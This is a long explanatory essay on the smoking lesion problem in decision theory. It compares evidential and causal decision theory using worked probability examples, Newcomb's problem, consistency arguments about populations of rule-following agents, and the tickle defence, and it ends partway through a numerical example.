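# The Smoking Lesion Problem: Why It Is Hard to Set Up Coherently, and What the Repaired Versions Show

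## The standard case and the two decision rules

The smoking lesion is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when the outcomes are uncertain. In it, smoking is harmless, but a hidden bodily defect, the lesion, inclines people to smoke and separately causes lung cancer in many of them. Smokers therefore get lung cancer far more often than non-smokers. A woman knows all this but doesn't know whether she has the lesion. She would enjoy smoking a little, but cares much more about not having cancer. The question is whether she should smoke.

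(Real smoking does cause lung cancer. The story swaps the true explanation of the statistics for a false one because the false one makes a useful puzzle.)

Most people answer that she may as well smoke, since abstaining will not remove the lesion if she has it. Philosophers care about the case because one of the two leading theories of rational choice, evidential decision theory (EDT), seems to advise against smoking. EDT values an act by the outcomes one would expect on learning that one performs it, and learning that she smokes would suggest that she has the lesion. The other theory, causal decision theory (CDT), values an act by the outcomes it can be expected to cause, ignoring what it merely indicates. Smoking causes some pleasure and no cancer, so CDT lets her smoke. Causal theorists have used the case for decades as a counterexample to EDT. Whether it is a good one depends on whether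 anyone could be in the position the story describes, which is less obvious than it seems.

### Where the case came from

The common cause was originally a serious medical hypothesis. In the 1950s, the statistician R. A. Fisher argued that the mounting statistics linking cigarettes with lung cancer did not by themselves show that smoking caused the disease, because a person's genes might dispose him both to smoke and to get cancer. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* says that tobacco companies promoted this explanation in the hope that people who believed it would go on smoking. Later evidence went against the hypothesis, but decision theorists kept using it as an example, and for a time they kept Fisher's name on it. *Rational Decision Theory*, a 1983 doctoral dissertation, lists "Fisher's smoking gene problem" among the well-known counterexamples to the evidential rule.

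The origin of the decision problem is less clear than the usual credits suggest. Robert Nozick's 1969 discussion of Newcomb's problem, the predictor puzzle described below, contained a case that had the right structure but did not involve smoking. In it, a man prefers an academic's life to an athlete's, but choosing it would be a sign that he had inherited something dangerous. Nozick was not satisfied with the example and admitted in a note that he could not see how to work out its details coherently.

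*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) credits the smoking version to Brian Skyrms and dates it to 1980. But Robert Stalnaker had already described a smoker in his *Letter to David Lewis*, written on 21 May 1972 and published as Stalnaker (1980). His case differs slightly from the standard one because the man thinks two explanations of the statistics equally likely. Either smoking causes cancer in some cases, or a genetic disposition to cancer goes along with a genetic tendency to the kind of nervousness that makes people smoke. Stalnaker added that, if the genetic explanation is true, the man has no independent way to find out whether he has the nervous disposition. Much of the later argument depends on that stipulation, which most retellings omit or mention only in passing.

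Stalnaker's letter also contained the first sketch of the causal rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the rule and made it public. Brad Armendt counts four founding versions of CDT: Gibbard and Harper's (drafted in 1976 and published in 1978), Howard Sobel's (1978), Skyrms's (1979) and David Lewis's (1981). Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* gave the evidential rule its standard form in 1965, and its second edition, in 1983, discussed a version of the smoking problem about nicotine addiction.

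Other writers have since changed the details to avoid a distracting false claim about tobacco. In one version, the parasite that causes toxoplasmosis makes people fond of cats as well as ill. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2010 version, the habit is chewing gum and the illness is an abscess. *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems* matches each part of Yudkowsky's version to a part of the smoking case.

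### The causal graph and the formulas

In a causal graph, each variable is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first variable directly causes the second. The standard case needs two arrows, one from the lesion to smoking and one from the lesion to cancer, so the lesion is a direct cause, or causal parent, of both. No arrow runs from smoking to cancer. If the graph includes the agent's utility (how well things go for her), then utility gets an arrow from smoking, which she enjoys, and another from cancer.

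In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, the statistician Arvid Sjölander (2026) adds an arrow from smoking to cancer to the same graph, so that it also covers populations in which smoking harms some people. Deleting that arrow gives the standard case. He treats the arrows as shorthand for equations. Whether someone smokes is a function of the lesion and a term for everything else that affects the choice, and whether she gets cancer is a function of the lesion and another such term. The model doesn't specify these functions, so the arrow from lesion to smoking implies that the lesion somehow influences the decision, but not how.

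To get from the graph to advice one needs probabilities. The conditional probability of B given A is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A),

provided that P(A) is above zero. If one thinks of a population, it is the share of the A-people who are also B-people. In the lesion world P(cancer | smoke) is well above P(cancer | abstain), and yet the difference disappears among people who are alike in whether they have the lesion. The lesion screens off smoking from cancer: anyone who already knows whether a person has it learns nothing more about her cancer risk from hearing that she smokes.

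CDT instead uses the probability of cancer if something set the act from outside, which is usually written do(a). In Sjölander's description of the procedure, one deletes the equation that normally determines smoking, fixes smoking at the value a, and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the graph, this cuts the arrow from the lesion to smoking. The lesion keeps its value because it lies upstream of the act, and cancer keeps its value because smoking has no arrow to cancer. Hence P(cancer | do(smoke)) and P(cancer | do(abstain)) both equal the overall rate of cancer in the population.

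Both theories tell the agent to maximise expected utility, which is an average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. They differ only in the probability that does the weighting. With o for an outcome and U for its utility,

EDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(a, o)

CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(a, o)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. Sjölander's gloss on the contrast is useful. The evidential figures compare the people who in fact smoke with the people who in fact do not. The causal figures compare a world in which everyone smokes with a world in which nobody does.

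The probabilities in both formulas are meant to be the agent's degrees of belief. Sjölander complains that decision theorists seldom distinguish these from the true frequencies. In the standard case the two match, because the agent believes the true statistics.

The founders of CDT did not write do(a), which came later, from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference. Stalnaker used the probability of a conditional, "if I were to smoke, I would get cancer", in place of the conditional probability. Skyrms and Lewis instead divided the possibilities into complete hypotheses K about the things that the agent cannot influence, and averaged over those:

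EU(a) = Σ P(K) × U(K and a).

Here the weights do not depend on the act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions yield equivalent recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold, and those assumptions hold in the smoking case.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives several serious attractions of the evidential rule, even though the rule can look like an elementary confusion of correlation with causation. Conditional probability has an exact definition, whereas philosophers have argued about causation for centuries, and Bertrand Russell wanted to expel the word from philosophy altogether. EDT also fits Jeffrey's account of desire, on which the evidential expected utility of an act is how desirable it would be for the act to be performed. A causal theorist has to hold that a rational person sometimes knowingly picks the less desirable of two acts.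 Stalnaker dismissed the evidential view, writing that "only an ostrich" would count raising the probability of a good state, without contributing to it, as a reason.

### A worked example

Suppose that half of all people have the lesion, and that 80 per cent of them smoke, compared with 20 per cent of people without it. Whether or not they smoke, 90 per cent of people with the lesion get cancer, compared with 10 per cent of people without it. Smoking is worth +10 to the agent and cancer −100.

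Out of 1,000 people, then, 500 have the lesion, and 400 of these smoke. Another 100 smokers come from the 500 without it. That makes 500 smokers, of whom 370 get cancer (360 with the lesion and 10 without), so P(cancer | smoke) = 0.74. Among the 500 abstainers 100 have the lesion, and 130 get cancer, so P(cancer | abstain) = 0.26. EDT uses these two figures:

Smoke: 10 − 0.74 × 100 = −64

Abstain: 0 − 0.26 × 100 = −26

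EDT says to abstain, by a margin of 38. CDT uses the overall rate of cancer, 500 in 1,000, for both acts:

Smoke: 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −40

Abstain: 0 − 0.5 × 100 = −50

CDT says to smoke, by a margin of 10, which is just the value of the smoking.

The method of Skyrms and Lewis gives the same causal figures and shows more clearly where the theories differ. Because the agent cannot influence the lesion, the first step is to calculate each act's expected utility with the lesion and without it.

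| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −80 | 0 |
| Abstain | −90 | −10 |

CDT and EDT use the same numbers from the table and differ only in whether the column weights may change from one row to the next. CDT weights the columns equally in both rows, because half the population has the lesion. EDT weights the columns 0.8 and 0.2 in the smoking row and 0.2 and 0.8 in the abstaining row, because 80 per cent of smokers have the lesion and only 20 per cent of abstainers do.

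EDT would advise against smoking even if the correlation were much weaker. Suppose the lesion raised the smoking rate only from 43 to 57 per cent, with everything else fixed. The gap in cancer risk between smokers and abstainers would shrink to about 11 percentage points. Since cancer counts as a loss of 100, this gap would still outweigh the pleasure of smoking, which is worth 10. At 44 and 56 per cent, the gap falls just below 10 points and EDT recommends smoking. With the original figures, the pleasure of smoking would have to exceed 48 for EDT to recommend it.

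*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* runs a similar calculation with other numbers and concludes that, under EDT, it should make no difference to a smoker whether cigarettes cause cancer or merely indicate it. In the example above, if there were no lesion and smoking itself raised the risk of cancer from 26 to 74 per cent, EDT would still assign −64 to smoking and −26 to abstaining. CDT would now assign the same values, so she should abstain under both rules. Someone who followed EDT and fully accepted the genetic explanation would still have a reason to quit.

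### The dominance argument

The table also supports an argument for smoking that needs no probabilities. Smoking leaves the agent 10 better off than abstaining whether or not she has the lesion. An act that does better than another in every possible state dominates it, and under the principle of dominance an agent should never choose a dominated act, so she should smoke.

The dominance principle can mislead in a well-known way, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrate with the same example of a student deciding whether to revise for an exam. She might reason that revising would waste her time whether she is going to pass or fail, so she should not revise. This reasoning fails because dominance is safe only when the states, here passing and failing, are independent of the acts, and revising affects whether she passes.

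Dominance cannot settle the dispute between causal and evidential theorists, because they disagree about what kind of independence it requires. Causal theorists require only that the acts have no influence on the states, so they accept the argument for smoking, since smoking does not influence the lesion. Evidential theorists require that the acts carry no information about the states. Smoking is evidence of the lesion, so they think the argument repeats the student's mistake.

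It does bring out how odd the evidential advice is. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supports the causal answer to Newcomb's problem by imagining a friend who knows the hidden facts, and the thought carries over easily. Suppose that a doctor has seen the agent's scan, wants only what is best for her and may say nothing except "smoke" or "don't". If the scan shows a lesion the doctor says "smoke", because the cancer risk is 90 per cent either way. If the scan is clear the doctor says "smoke" again. The agent can work this out without asking. If she follows EDT and abstains, she acts against advice that she knows any well-informed friend would give. EDT itself would side with the doctor if she could read the scan, since the lesion screens off smoking from cancer. (The most common defence of EDT starts here, from the thought that her own craving for a cigarette may tell her what the scan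 would.)

### Newcomb's problem, and why causal theorists preferred the lesion

The dispute began with Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already predicted her choice, and put the million in the closed box only if it predicted she would take that box alone. Taking both is $1,000 better whatever the closed box contains, so dominance and CDT favour taking both. But taking the closed box alone is strong evidence that the million is inside. If the predictor is right 95 per cent of the time, EDT values taking the closed box alone at $950,000 and taking both at $51,000.

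People who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, and causal theorists who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. This is the basis of the "Why ain'cha rich?" objection to CDT, named after a paper that Lewis published in 1981: if the causal rule is so rational, why do the people who follow it end up poor? Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes an analogy to air travel. Business-class passengers are richer on average than economy passengers, but it does not follow that buying a business-class ticket makes anyone rich. On this view, the one-boxers were lucky in the boxes they were offered, and each could have had another $1,000 by taking both. Some causal theorists also grant that it would be rational to turn oneself into a one-boxer before the prediction, but deny that one-boxing is rational when the time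 comes to choose.

These replies are consistent, but they have not persuaded the other side, and philosophers are still divided over Newcomb's problem after more than fifty years. The smoking lesion gave causal theorists a stronger example. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, contrasts the split over Newcomb's boxes with the smoking case, where almost everyone agrees that abstaining is the wrong advice. The smoking case also relies on an ordinary kind of gene, one with two effects, rather than a being with uncanny powers.

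Causal theorists could use the smoking lesion to argue by analogy for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares make the analogy exact by giving the smoker Newcomb's payoffs, with $1,000 for smoking and $1,000,000 for not dying of cancer. In their version, the lesion causes cancer 99 per cent of the time. In both problems, something the agent's act cannot affect has already settled whether she gets the million, and she then chooses whether to take a guaranteed thousand. The argument is that if it is silly to refuse the cigarette, it is also silly to leave the thousand in the transparent box.

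The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument can also be made against smokers, who average −64 in the worked example while abstainers average −26. Hardly anyone finds this troubling. Smokers do worse on average because more of them already had the lesion, but they do better than abstainers both among people with the lesion and among people without it. A causal theorist will add that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where among people with a full box, those who take both boxes are richer.

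Yudkowsky and Soares think that a rational agent smokes but takes one box, and they deny that the two cases are fully parallel. They point out that a follower of CDT would commit to taking one box if she could do so before the prediction, because the commitment would cause the million to be there. She would not commit to abstaining from cigarettes, because that would not improve her chances of survival. The worked example supports this. If a law stopped everyone from smoking, half the population would still have the lesion and the average would be −50, which is worse than the −40 when everyone smokes and far worse than the −26 that abstainers average in the story. Abstaining would also stop being evidence about the lesion, since everyone would abstain.

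## Why the correlation is hard to sustain among people who choose by a rule

In the worked example, the smoking rates are simply given as 80 per cent for people with the lesion and 20 per cent for people without it, with no account of how these people decide whether to smoke. If they all follow EDT and know the statistics, then by the example's own arithmetic they should abstain, by a margin of 38. Hardly anyone would then smoke, with or without the lesion, so the rates used in that calculation would be wrong.

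For this reason Abram Demski (2017), in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, calls the problem "ill-posed". The case assumes that people with the lesion are more likely to smoke. Demski finds this inconsistent with their being EDT agents, who would have no inclination to smoke once they knew the set-up. (He thinks that a companion case, the Murder Lesion, has a similar fault.)

A lesion could easily correlate with smoking among ordinary people, who smoke for all sorts of reasons. The correlation becomes hard to sustain when everyone in the population reasons in the same way as the agent who is asking for advice.

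### Testing the case for consistency

Suppose there are 100,000 people, half of them with the lesion, and the payoffs and cancer rates are the same as in the worked example. They all have the same tastes, follow EDT and know their population's statistics. The lesion doesn't affect what they want or how they think. To keep the conditional probabilities defined, suppose also that 2 per cent of them slip and do the opposite of what they decided, and that these slips are independent of the lesion.

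How strong a correlation would deter them? The lesion raises the risk of cancer by 80 percentage points, so

EU(smoke) − EU(abstain) = 10 − 80 × [P(lesion | smoke) − P(lesion | abstain)].

EDT therefore advises against smoking only if the difference in the square brackets is above 0.125.

Suppose everyone decides to abstain. Of the 50,000 people with the lesion, 1,000 slip and smoke, and so do 1,000 of the 50,000 without it. Half of the smokers have the lesion, and so do half of the abstainers, so the difference in lesion rates is zero. The expected utility is now −40 for smoking and −50 for abstaining. Everyone's decision to abstain has removed the correlation that was their reason for abstaining, so an EDT agent who knows the new figures will smoke.

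If everyone decides to smoke, the 2 per cent who slip abstain, and again half of the smokers and half of the abstainers have the lesion. Smoking is still better by 10, so nobody has a reason to change.

A mix of smokers and abstainers can't last in this population. It would last only if EDT rated the two acts equally, which requires a difference of exactly 0.125. But the lesion affects neither tastes nor reasoning here, so people with the lesion smoke at the same rate as people without it, and the difference is always zero. Universal smoking is therefore the only stable state. In that state, smoking is no evidence of the lesion, and EDT gives the same advice as CDT.

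Old statistics could delay this result. If the published figures came from an earlier generation who smoked out of habit, at rates of 80 and 20 per cent, EDT agents would abstain until someone ran a new survey. A causal theorist can fairly point out that CDT would have given the right advice all along. Still, the EDT agents would go wrong because they believed something false about their own population, and the smoking lesion problem was meant to show that EDT gives bad advice to someone whose beliefs are true.

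To repair the case, one has to say how the lesion causes people to smoke. It might change what they want, change the rule they use to decide, or make them smoke regardless of what they decide.

### Through what people want

The most natural reading is that the lesion gives people a taste for smoking. If smoking is worth +10 to those who have the lesion and −1 to everyone else, a population of careful EDT agents can sustain a perfect correlation between the lesion and smoking, apart from slips, because the agents with the lesion like smoking and choose it, while the others don't.

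The correlation no longer gives anyone a reason to avoid smoking. A woman who knows that she likes smoking already knows that she probably has the lesion, so she learns nothing more about it by lighting a cigarette. This argument is called the tickle defence. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Radford Neal (2026) says more generally that EDT gives the intuitive answer if the common cause works through the agent's beliefs or preferences and she is sufficiently aware of them. For EDT and CDT to give different answers, the agent must be ignorant of her own tastes, which is the assumption behind Demski's smoking robots.

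Changing the disease does not remove this difficulty. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry, *Smoking Lesion*, calls the case "needlessly confusing" and recommends the toxoplasmosis version, but people generally know whether they are fond of cats.

### Through the decision rule

The lesion might influence how people decide rather than what they desire, so that those who have it tend to reason causally and those who lack it tend to reason evidentially. Nozick discussed a case of this kind in 1969. Arif Ahmed, whose 2014 book defends evidential decision theory, calls the idea absurd.

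Ahmed's argument, which Neal quotes at length, concerns people who have never heard of the correlation. If a lesion causes smoking, it should cause smoking among them too. But these people have no reason to think that smoking is a sign of anything, so they would make the same choice under either EDT or CDT. A lesion that only turned evidential reasoners into causal ones would therefore not change whether they smoke. Ahmed concludes that the lesion must act through something other than the decision rule.

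Neal accepts this reasoning for the population that Ahmed has in mind and then describes another. In this second population, everyone once believed that smoking was correlated with cancer but didn't cause it. In fact, there was no correlation at the time. Everyone wanted to smoke, but they wanted to avoid cancer much more. Acting on their shared belief, some people smoked and others refrained. Researchers later found that a correlation had appeared. They randomly assigned people to smoke or not, enforced the assignment, and found no difference in cancer rates. They also interviewed smokers and non-smokers and found no difference in what they believed or wanted. All this is now common knowledge in the population. The only remaining explanation seems to be that something affects both people's risk of cancer and the rule by which they decide whether to smoke.

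Neal admits that the story is "rather implausible", though he thinks it is not much more implausible than the usual one. It does answer Ahmed, because everyone in this world knows about the correlation.

It also passes the consistency test. Suppose that 80 per cent of people with the lesion and 20 per cent of people without it follow CDT, and everyone else follows EDT. The CDT followers smoke whatever the statistics are. If the EDT followers abstain, the smoking rates are 80 and 20 per cent, as in the worked example. At those rates EDT favours abstaining, so the EDT followers do abstain, the rates stay where they are, and everyone's beliefs about them are true. People who choose by a rule can therefore sustain the correlation, provided that they don't all choose by the same rule.

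Eells, who worked out a version of the tickle defence, had a different objection, which Neal also quotes. He held that a common cause could change a rational person's probabilities and desires, but not her choice of decision rule, since being rational already fixes the rule. Neal replies that this works only if nobody in the population has made a mistake about decision theory. Newcomb's problem has been disputed for decades, so whichever side is right, many careful people who tried hard to be rational have been wrong for a long time.

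This seems to me a good answer to Eells, but Neal's case has a weakness that he leaves unexplored.

 

An EDT follower who knows that she follows EDT already has most of the evidence about the lesion that her act could give her. Out of every 1,000 people, 500 follow EDT, and only 100 of those have the lesion, so her chance of having it is 20 per cent. If EDT followers occasionally slip and smoke for reasons unconnected with the lesion, the chance is still 20 per cent among those who slip. On those figures, smoking is worth 10 − 26 = −16 to her and abstaining is worth −26, so by EDT she should smoke. The other EDT followers can make the same calculation, and once they all smoke, the correlation disappears from the population.

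The case therefore needs an agent who doesn't know which rule she will act on until she acts. Neal stipulates that nothing informative precedes the decision, and allows that people may use a rule unconsciously. Someone who has written out the EDT formula and is filling in the numbers hardly fits that description. A much better fit is someone who finds both the causal and the evidential argument tempting and can't tell which she will follow.

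Neal notes with some surprise that Ahmed himself relies on this kind of ignorance elsewhere. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Ahmed imagines that the players share a chancy mechanism of deliberation. A player may then know her beliefs, her desires and even her inclination halfway through deliberating, and still have to finish to find out what she will choose. Until then, her choice is evidence about the other player's. If a prisoner can be ignorant of her choice in this way, it is hard to see why it should be absurd for a smoker to be.

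Neal thinks one should smoke even when the lesion affects the rule. He asks the reader to imagine noticing that people who decide rationally get cancer more often than people who decide irrationally, perhaps because one gene affects both thinking and the risk of cancer. He suggests that no one would expect to avoid cancer by doing something she considers irrational. He concedes that the familiar criticism that abstainers "could have done better" is somewhat weaker here, because people without the lesion would need an unusual effort to reason their way to smoking.

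He also challenges evidential theorists to explain why they would smoke when the lesion affects desire but abstain when it affects the rule. They can answer that in the first case the agent can already infer from her craving that she probably has the lesion, whereas in the second she has no such evidence before she chooses. The two theories originally disagreed about whether that difference should matter, and they still do here, but the statistics in this version are at least consistent.

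### Past deliberation altogether

A cruder lesion could simply make people smoke against their own decision. Suppose that half the population has the lesion and everyone decides to abstain, but 10 per cent of people with the lesion slip into smoking, compared with 1 per cent of people without it. The overall smoking rate is

0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.055,

and so

P(lesion | smoke) = 0.050 / 0.055 ≈ 0.91

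P(lesion | abstain) = 0.450 / 0.945 ≈ 0.48.

The difference of 0.43 is far above the 0.125 needed to deter an EDT agent. With the usual payoffs, smoking comes out at about −73 and abstaining at about −48. Everyone's decision to abstain leaves the correlation intact, because the correlation never depended on anyone's decision. (Universal smoking is stable as well, as long as the few people who slip into abstaining are not mostly people without the lesion.)

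The smokers in this population chose to abstain but smoked anyway. A decision theory is supposed to compare the options open to the agent, which here are deciding to smoke and deciding to abstain. The earlier figures compared bodily movements instead. If deciding to smoke has no connection with the lesion, her chance of having it is 0.5 whichever way she decides. Deciding to smoke is then worth 10 − 50 = −40. Deciding to abstain is worth 0.55 − 50 = −49.45, since she still has a 5.5 per cent chance of smoking by accident and enjoying it. EDT therefore recommends smoking.

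One could reply that the agent can't tell a slip from a choice. The lesion might occasionally take over her reasoning and make her smoke, while leaving her convinced that she had thought it through. Reaching the conclusion "smoke" would then be evidence of the lesion. But the lesion would now be a hidden cause of her deliberation instead of bypassing it, and it is no longer obvious that she is following EDT when this happens.

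A commenter on the online post *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* poses a dilemma. If the lesion doesn't affect the ability to reason, a reasoned decision to smoke has no correlation with cancer. If it impairs that ability, the question is ill defined, because the agent may be unable to carry out some of the strategies being considered. The second conclusion is too hasty, because an agent with an unreliable mind can still want to know what to do with it. One can specify her case by stating how often the lesion interferes and what she can detect, but the standard story omits both details.

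### Whose statistics apply to the agent?

Defenders of the case may say that the population was never supposed to consist of EDT agents. Most of the smokers could be ordinary people, and one EDT agent could read about them in a medical journal. The correlation would then be real, but it is uncertain whether it would apply to her.

Suppose that 90,000 of the 100,000 people follow EDT and slip 2 per cent of the time, as before. The other 10,000 act from habit, and 80 per cent of those with the lesion smoke, as do 20 per cent of those without it. If the EDT followers all decide to abstain, there are 6,800 smokers, of whom 4,900, or 72 per cent, have the lesion, compared with 48 per cent of abstainers. Someone who treated herself as a random member of this population would be deterred from smoking, by a margin of about 9. But the correlation comes entirely from the people who act from habit,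 since exactly half of the 1,800 EDT followers who slipped have the lesion.

An agent who knows that she follows EDT should use the second set of figures, because EDT conditions on everything she knows, including how she makes her decisions. If she used the figures for the whole population, she would be ignoring relevant information, like a non-smoker who buys life insurance at the average rate for smokers and non-smokers combined.

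A serious objection is that if a follower of EDT may set aside the smoking statistics because they come from people who do not decide as she does, she can seemingly set aside any evidence she dislikes. Nearly everything anyone knows about the results of actions comes from people who have never heard of EDT. Suppose that everyone on record as having fallen off a cliff was drunk at the time. A sober follower of EDT could say that those people did not decide as she does, so their deaths are no evidence about what would happen to her.

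But a fall is deadly because of what happens after the person leaves the edge, regardless of how she came to leave it. In the smoking story, the link between smoking and cancer depends on what made the person smoke, so a change in how people decide can remove it. The EDT agent needs a specific reason to think that a correlation fails among people like her. The consistency test gives her one for smoking, but she has no comparable reason for cliffs.

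A causal theorist will object that this explanation is causal, and that an agent who needs it has borrowed from CDT. The evidential theorist can answer that under EDT, causal knowledge can affect an agent's beliefs but has no further role once the probabilities are settled. Much of their disagreement is about whether this distinction is legitimate or the view is a form of CDT.

Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the debate is misplaced for a related reason. They distinguish conditioning on an event from conditioning on an action that brings the event about. As Stern summarises the result in *Decision and Intervention* (2019), an agent who maximises conditional expected utility will follow the causal theorist's advice if she represents herself as intervening, and the evidential theorist's if she does not. An intervention here is a cause of the act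 that is independent of the act's usual causes. Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of an experiment in which people take a treatment because someone is paying them to, so taking it no longer reflects how much they care about their health.

In the lesion case, the proposal treats the agent's deliberation as it treated the payment. If her reasoning is independent of the lesion, then for her P(cancer | smoke) equals P(cancer | do(smoke)), and EDT and CDT agree, but they may disagree if the lesion affects her reasoning. The proposal doesn't settle which she should believe, and Stern notes that Glymour and Meek take no stand on it.

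### Two attempts to make the case exact

Yudkowsky and Soares ran into these problems when they tried to write the case as a set of probabilities and a graph. Their paper defends functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent should ask which output of her decision procedure would have the best results. They compare three imaginary agents, Eve, Carl and Fiona, who follow EDT, CDT and FDT respectively.

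The model used for Eve and Carl is a model of Newcomb's problem with the labels changed. A disposition to take both boxes becomes the lesion, and an empty box becomes death. In this model everyone who smokes has the lesion and nobody who abstains does, so Eve abstains. Carl smokes, as any follower of CDT would.

Fiona needs a new graph, and to draw it they have to say what the lesion does. They give her two possible utility functions. With the lesion she values smoking at $1,000, and without it at −$1. She cannot tell which of the two she is using. Each goes with its own decision procedure, and the lesion determines which procedure controls her act. Let p be her probability of having the lesion, and q the probability that she would smoke if she were running the other procedure. When Fiona has the lesion, her calculation is

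EU(smoke) = p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

EU(refrain) = p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000).

Surviving is worth $1,000,000, so the $10,000 is a 1 per cent chance of surviving and the $990,000 is a 99 per cent chance. The second term is the same in both lines because, if she lacks the lesion, the procedure she is considering doesn't control what she does. The expected value of smoking is therefore higher by p × $1,000.

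Yudkowsky and Soares build a model of the dilemma but then advise philosophers to abandon it. Eells had objected that the dilemma makes people choose without knowing their own desires, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this is contrived. They also consider the case unfair to EDT: "Eve's distribution lies to her!" If Eve lives among EDT agents, none of them smoke, so there is no correlation. Her probabilities could be accurate only if the people around her decided by some other procedure, and she would have to know neither that nor her own desires.

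This is the first half of the consistency test. They stop at the point where everyone abstains and don't ask what Eve would do once she learned that the correlation had gone. But they correctly identify what the case requires, and Neal's story, published nine years later, comes close to meeting it. His smokers and abstainers use different procedures, and the agent doesn't know in advance which one is hers.

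Sjölander gives the decision procedure a place in the model for everyone. To the equations for the lesion, smoking and cancer he adds a variable D for the decision theory that a person follows and a variable M for her picture of the population. Smoking then depends on four things:

smoking = f(D, M, lesion, other factors).

For anyone who follows EDT or CDT, D and M together determine the act, so the lesion has no separate effect on it. Sjölander concludes that the lesion can affect smoking in this model only if some people follow neither theory. He assumes for simplicity that the lesion does not influence D or M, but says that one can add such an influence. An arrow from the lesion to D would produce Neal's case.

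He also proves that if people's pictures of the population are correct, all followers of EDT choose the same act, and so do all followers of CDT. The proof depends on an unusual feature of his definitions, in which both theories maximise average utility in the population. A person's own fondness for smoking doesn't enter into it, so the definitions exclude the most natural way for a lesion to work. (Sjölander proposes a third theory, personal decision theory, that tells each agent to maximise her own utility instead.)

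Sjölander sees "a touch of circularity" in the assumption that EDT agents have correct pictures, because their acts and the conditional averages depend on each other. He answers that the picture is in the agent's mind before she acts and causes her act, and that once everyone has acted, the facts may turn out to match it. This removes the logical circle but doesn't guarantee a match. In the population of the consistency test, a picture in which smoking is bad news makes everyone abstain, which makes the picture false.

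The same problem affects his comparison of the two theories. He imagines a policy-maker who can make the whole population follow one theory, and he proves that average utility under CDT is at least as high as under EDT. In the worked example, universal CDT gives −40 and universal EDT gives −50. But he assumes that the EDT agents base their beliefs on the population before the policy-maker stepped in, when people with the lesion smoked more. If she taught everyone EDT and then published new statistics, and a few people had smoked by random error so that there were smokers to count, the EDT agents would start smoking and the gap of 10 would close.

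## The tickle defence: knowing one's own urge

The tickle defence depends on the smoker noticing her craving before she decides. Its defenders have had to specify what she must know about herself, and how the lesion must work, for EDT to permit smoking.

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, defines a tickle as a reliable signal of the hidden state. His example is a tickle in the little finger that occurs if and only if Newcomb's predictor has put the million in the box. Someone who feels it knows the box is full, so she learns nothing more about it from her choice. The craving plays the same role in the smoking case.

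### The premises

The philosopher Ellery Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality*, published the most thorough version in 1982. Applied to smoking, it runs as follows:

1. The lesion makes a rational person smoke only by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking the best act, and she knows this.
2. She knows what those beliefs and desires are.
3. Given that knowledge, she would learn nothing more about the lesion from the fact that she smokes.
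4. Her probability of cancer is therefore the same whether she smokes or abstains, and EDT recommends smoking for the pleasure of it.

The first premise excludes a lesion that moves her hand against her will, and one that changes the rule by which she decides. The second premise replaces the bodily tickle with what Eells called a metatickle, a proposition about the agent's own beliefs and desires. An agent would have a tickle in the finger only by luck, but as Huttegger explains, Eells thought that a sophisticated agent always has a metatickle. Eells could therefore argue that EDT not only permits smoking but gives the same prescriptions as dominance and CDT in all the alleged counterexamples, and in general.

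Richard Jeffrey offered a variant in defence of his own theory. He held that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation, which may differ from those she started with. A smoker who begins unsure how much she wants a cigarette may know by the time she chooses. (Whether thinking about a decision can really supply this knowledge is a further question.)

Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, uses the same two premises but requires less self-knowledge. The agent need only know enough about her beliefs and desires for her act to provide no further evidence about them. He also draws on Paul Horwich's idea that an agent could not apply a decision rule at all without knowing her own probabilities and utilities. Anyone in a position to use EDT should therefore already have the knowledge that the defence requires.

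Eells's original argument also assumed that the common cause screens off its two effects from each other, as it does in the standard smoking case. In *Common causes and decision theory*, Eells and Sober (1986) defended EDT without this assumption. They held that the defence rests on assumptions about rational deliberation and none about the nature of causality.

### The urge in numbers

Suppose that the lesion in the worked example acts through an urge. The urge occurs in 90 per cent of people with the lesion and 10 per cent of people without it. People smoke with probability 0.875 if they have the urge and 0.125 if they don't. This reproduces the old smoking rates:

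P(smoke | lesion) = 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8

P(smoke | no lesion) = 0.1 × 0.875 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.2.

Smoking is still worth +10 to everyone and cancer −100. In a population of 8,000, the numbers come out as follows.

| | Urge, smoke | Urge, abstain | No urge, smoke | No urge, abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 3,150 | 450 | 50 | 350 |
| No lesion | 350 | 50 | 450 | 3,150 |
| Share with lesion | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |

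Over the whole population, 80 per cent of smokers have the lesion and only 20 per cent of abstainers do. Among people with the urge, the figure is 90 per cent for smokers and abstainers alike. A woman who feels the urge therefore has a cancer risk of

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

whatever she does, and EDT gives

Smoke: 10 − 82 = −72

Abstain: 0 − 82 = −82.

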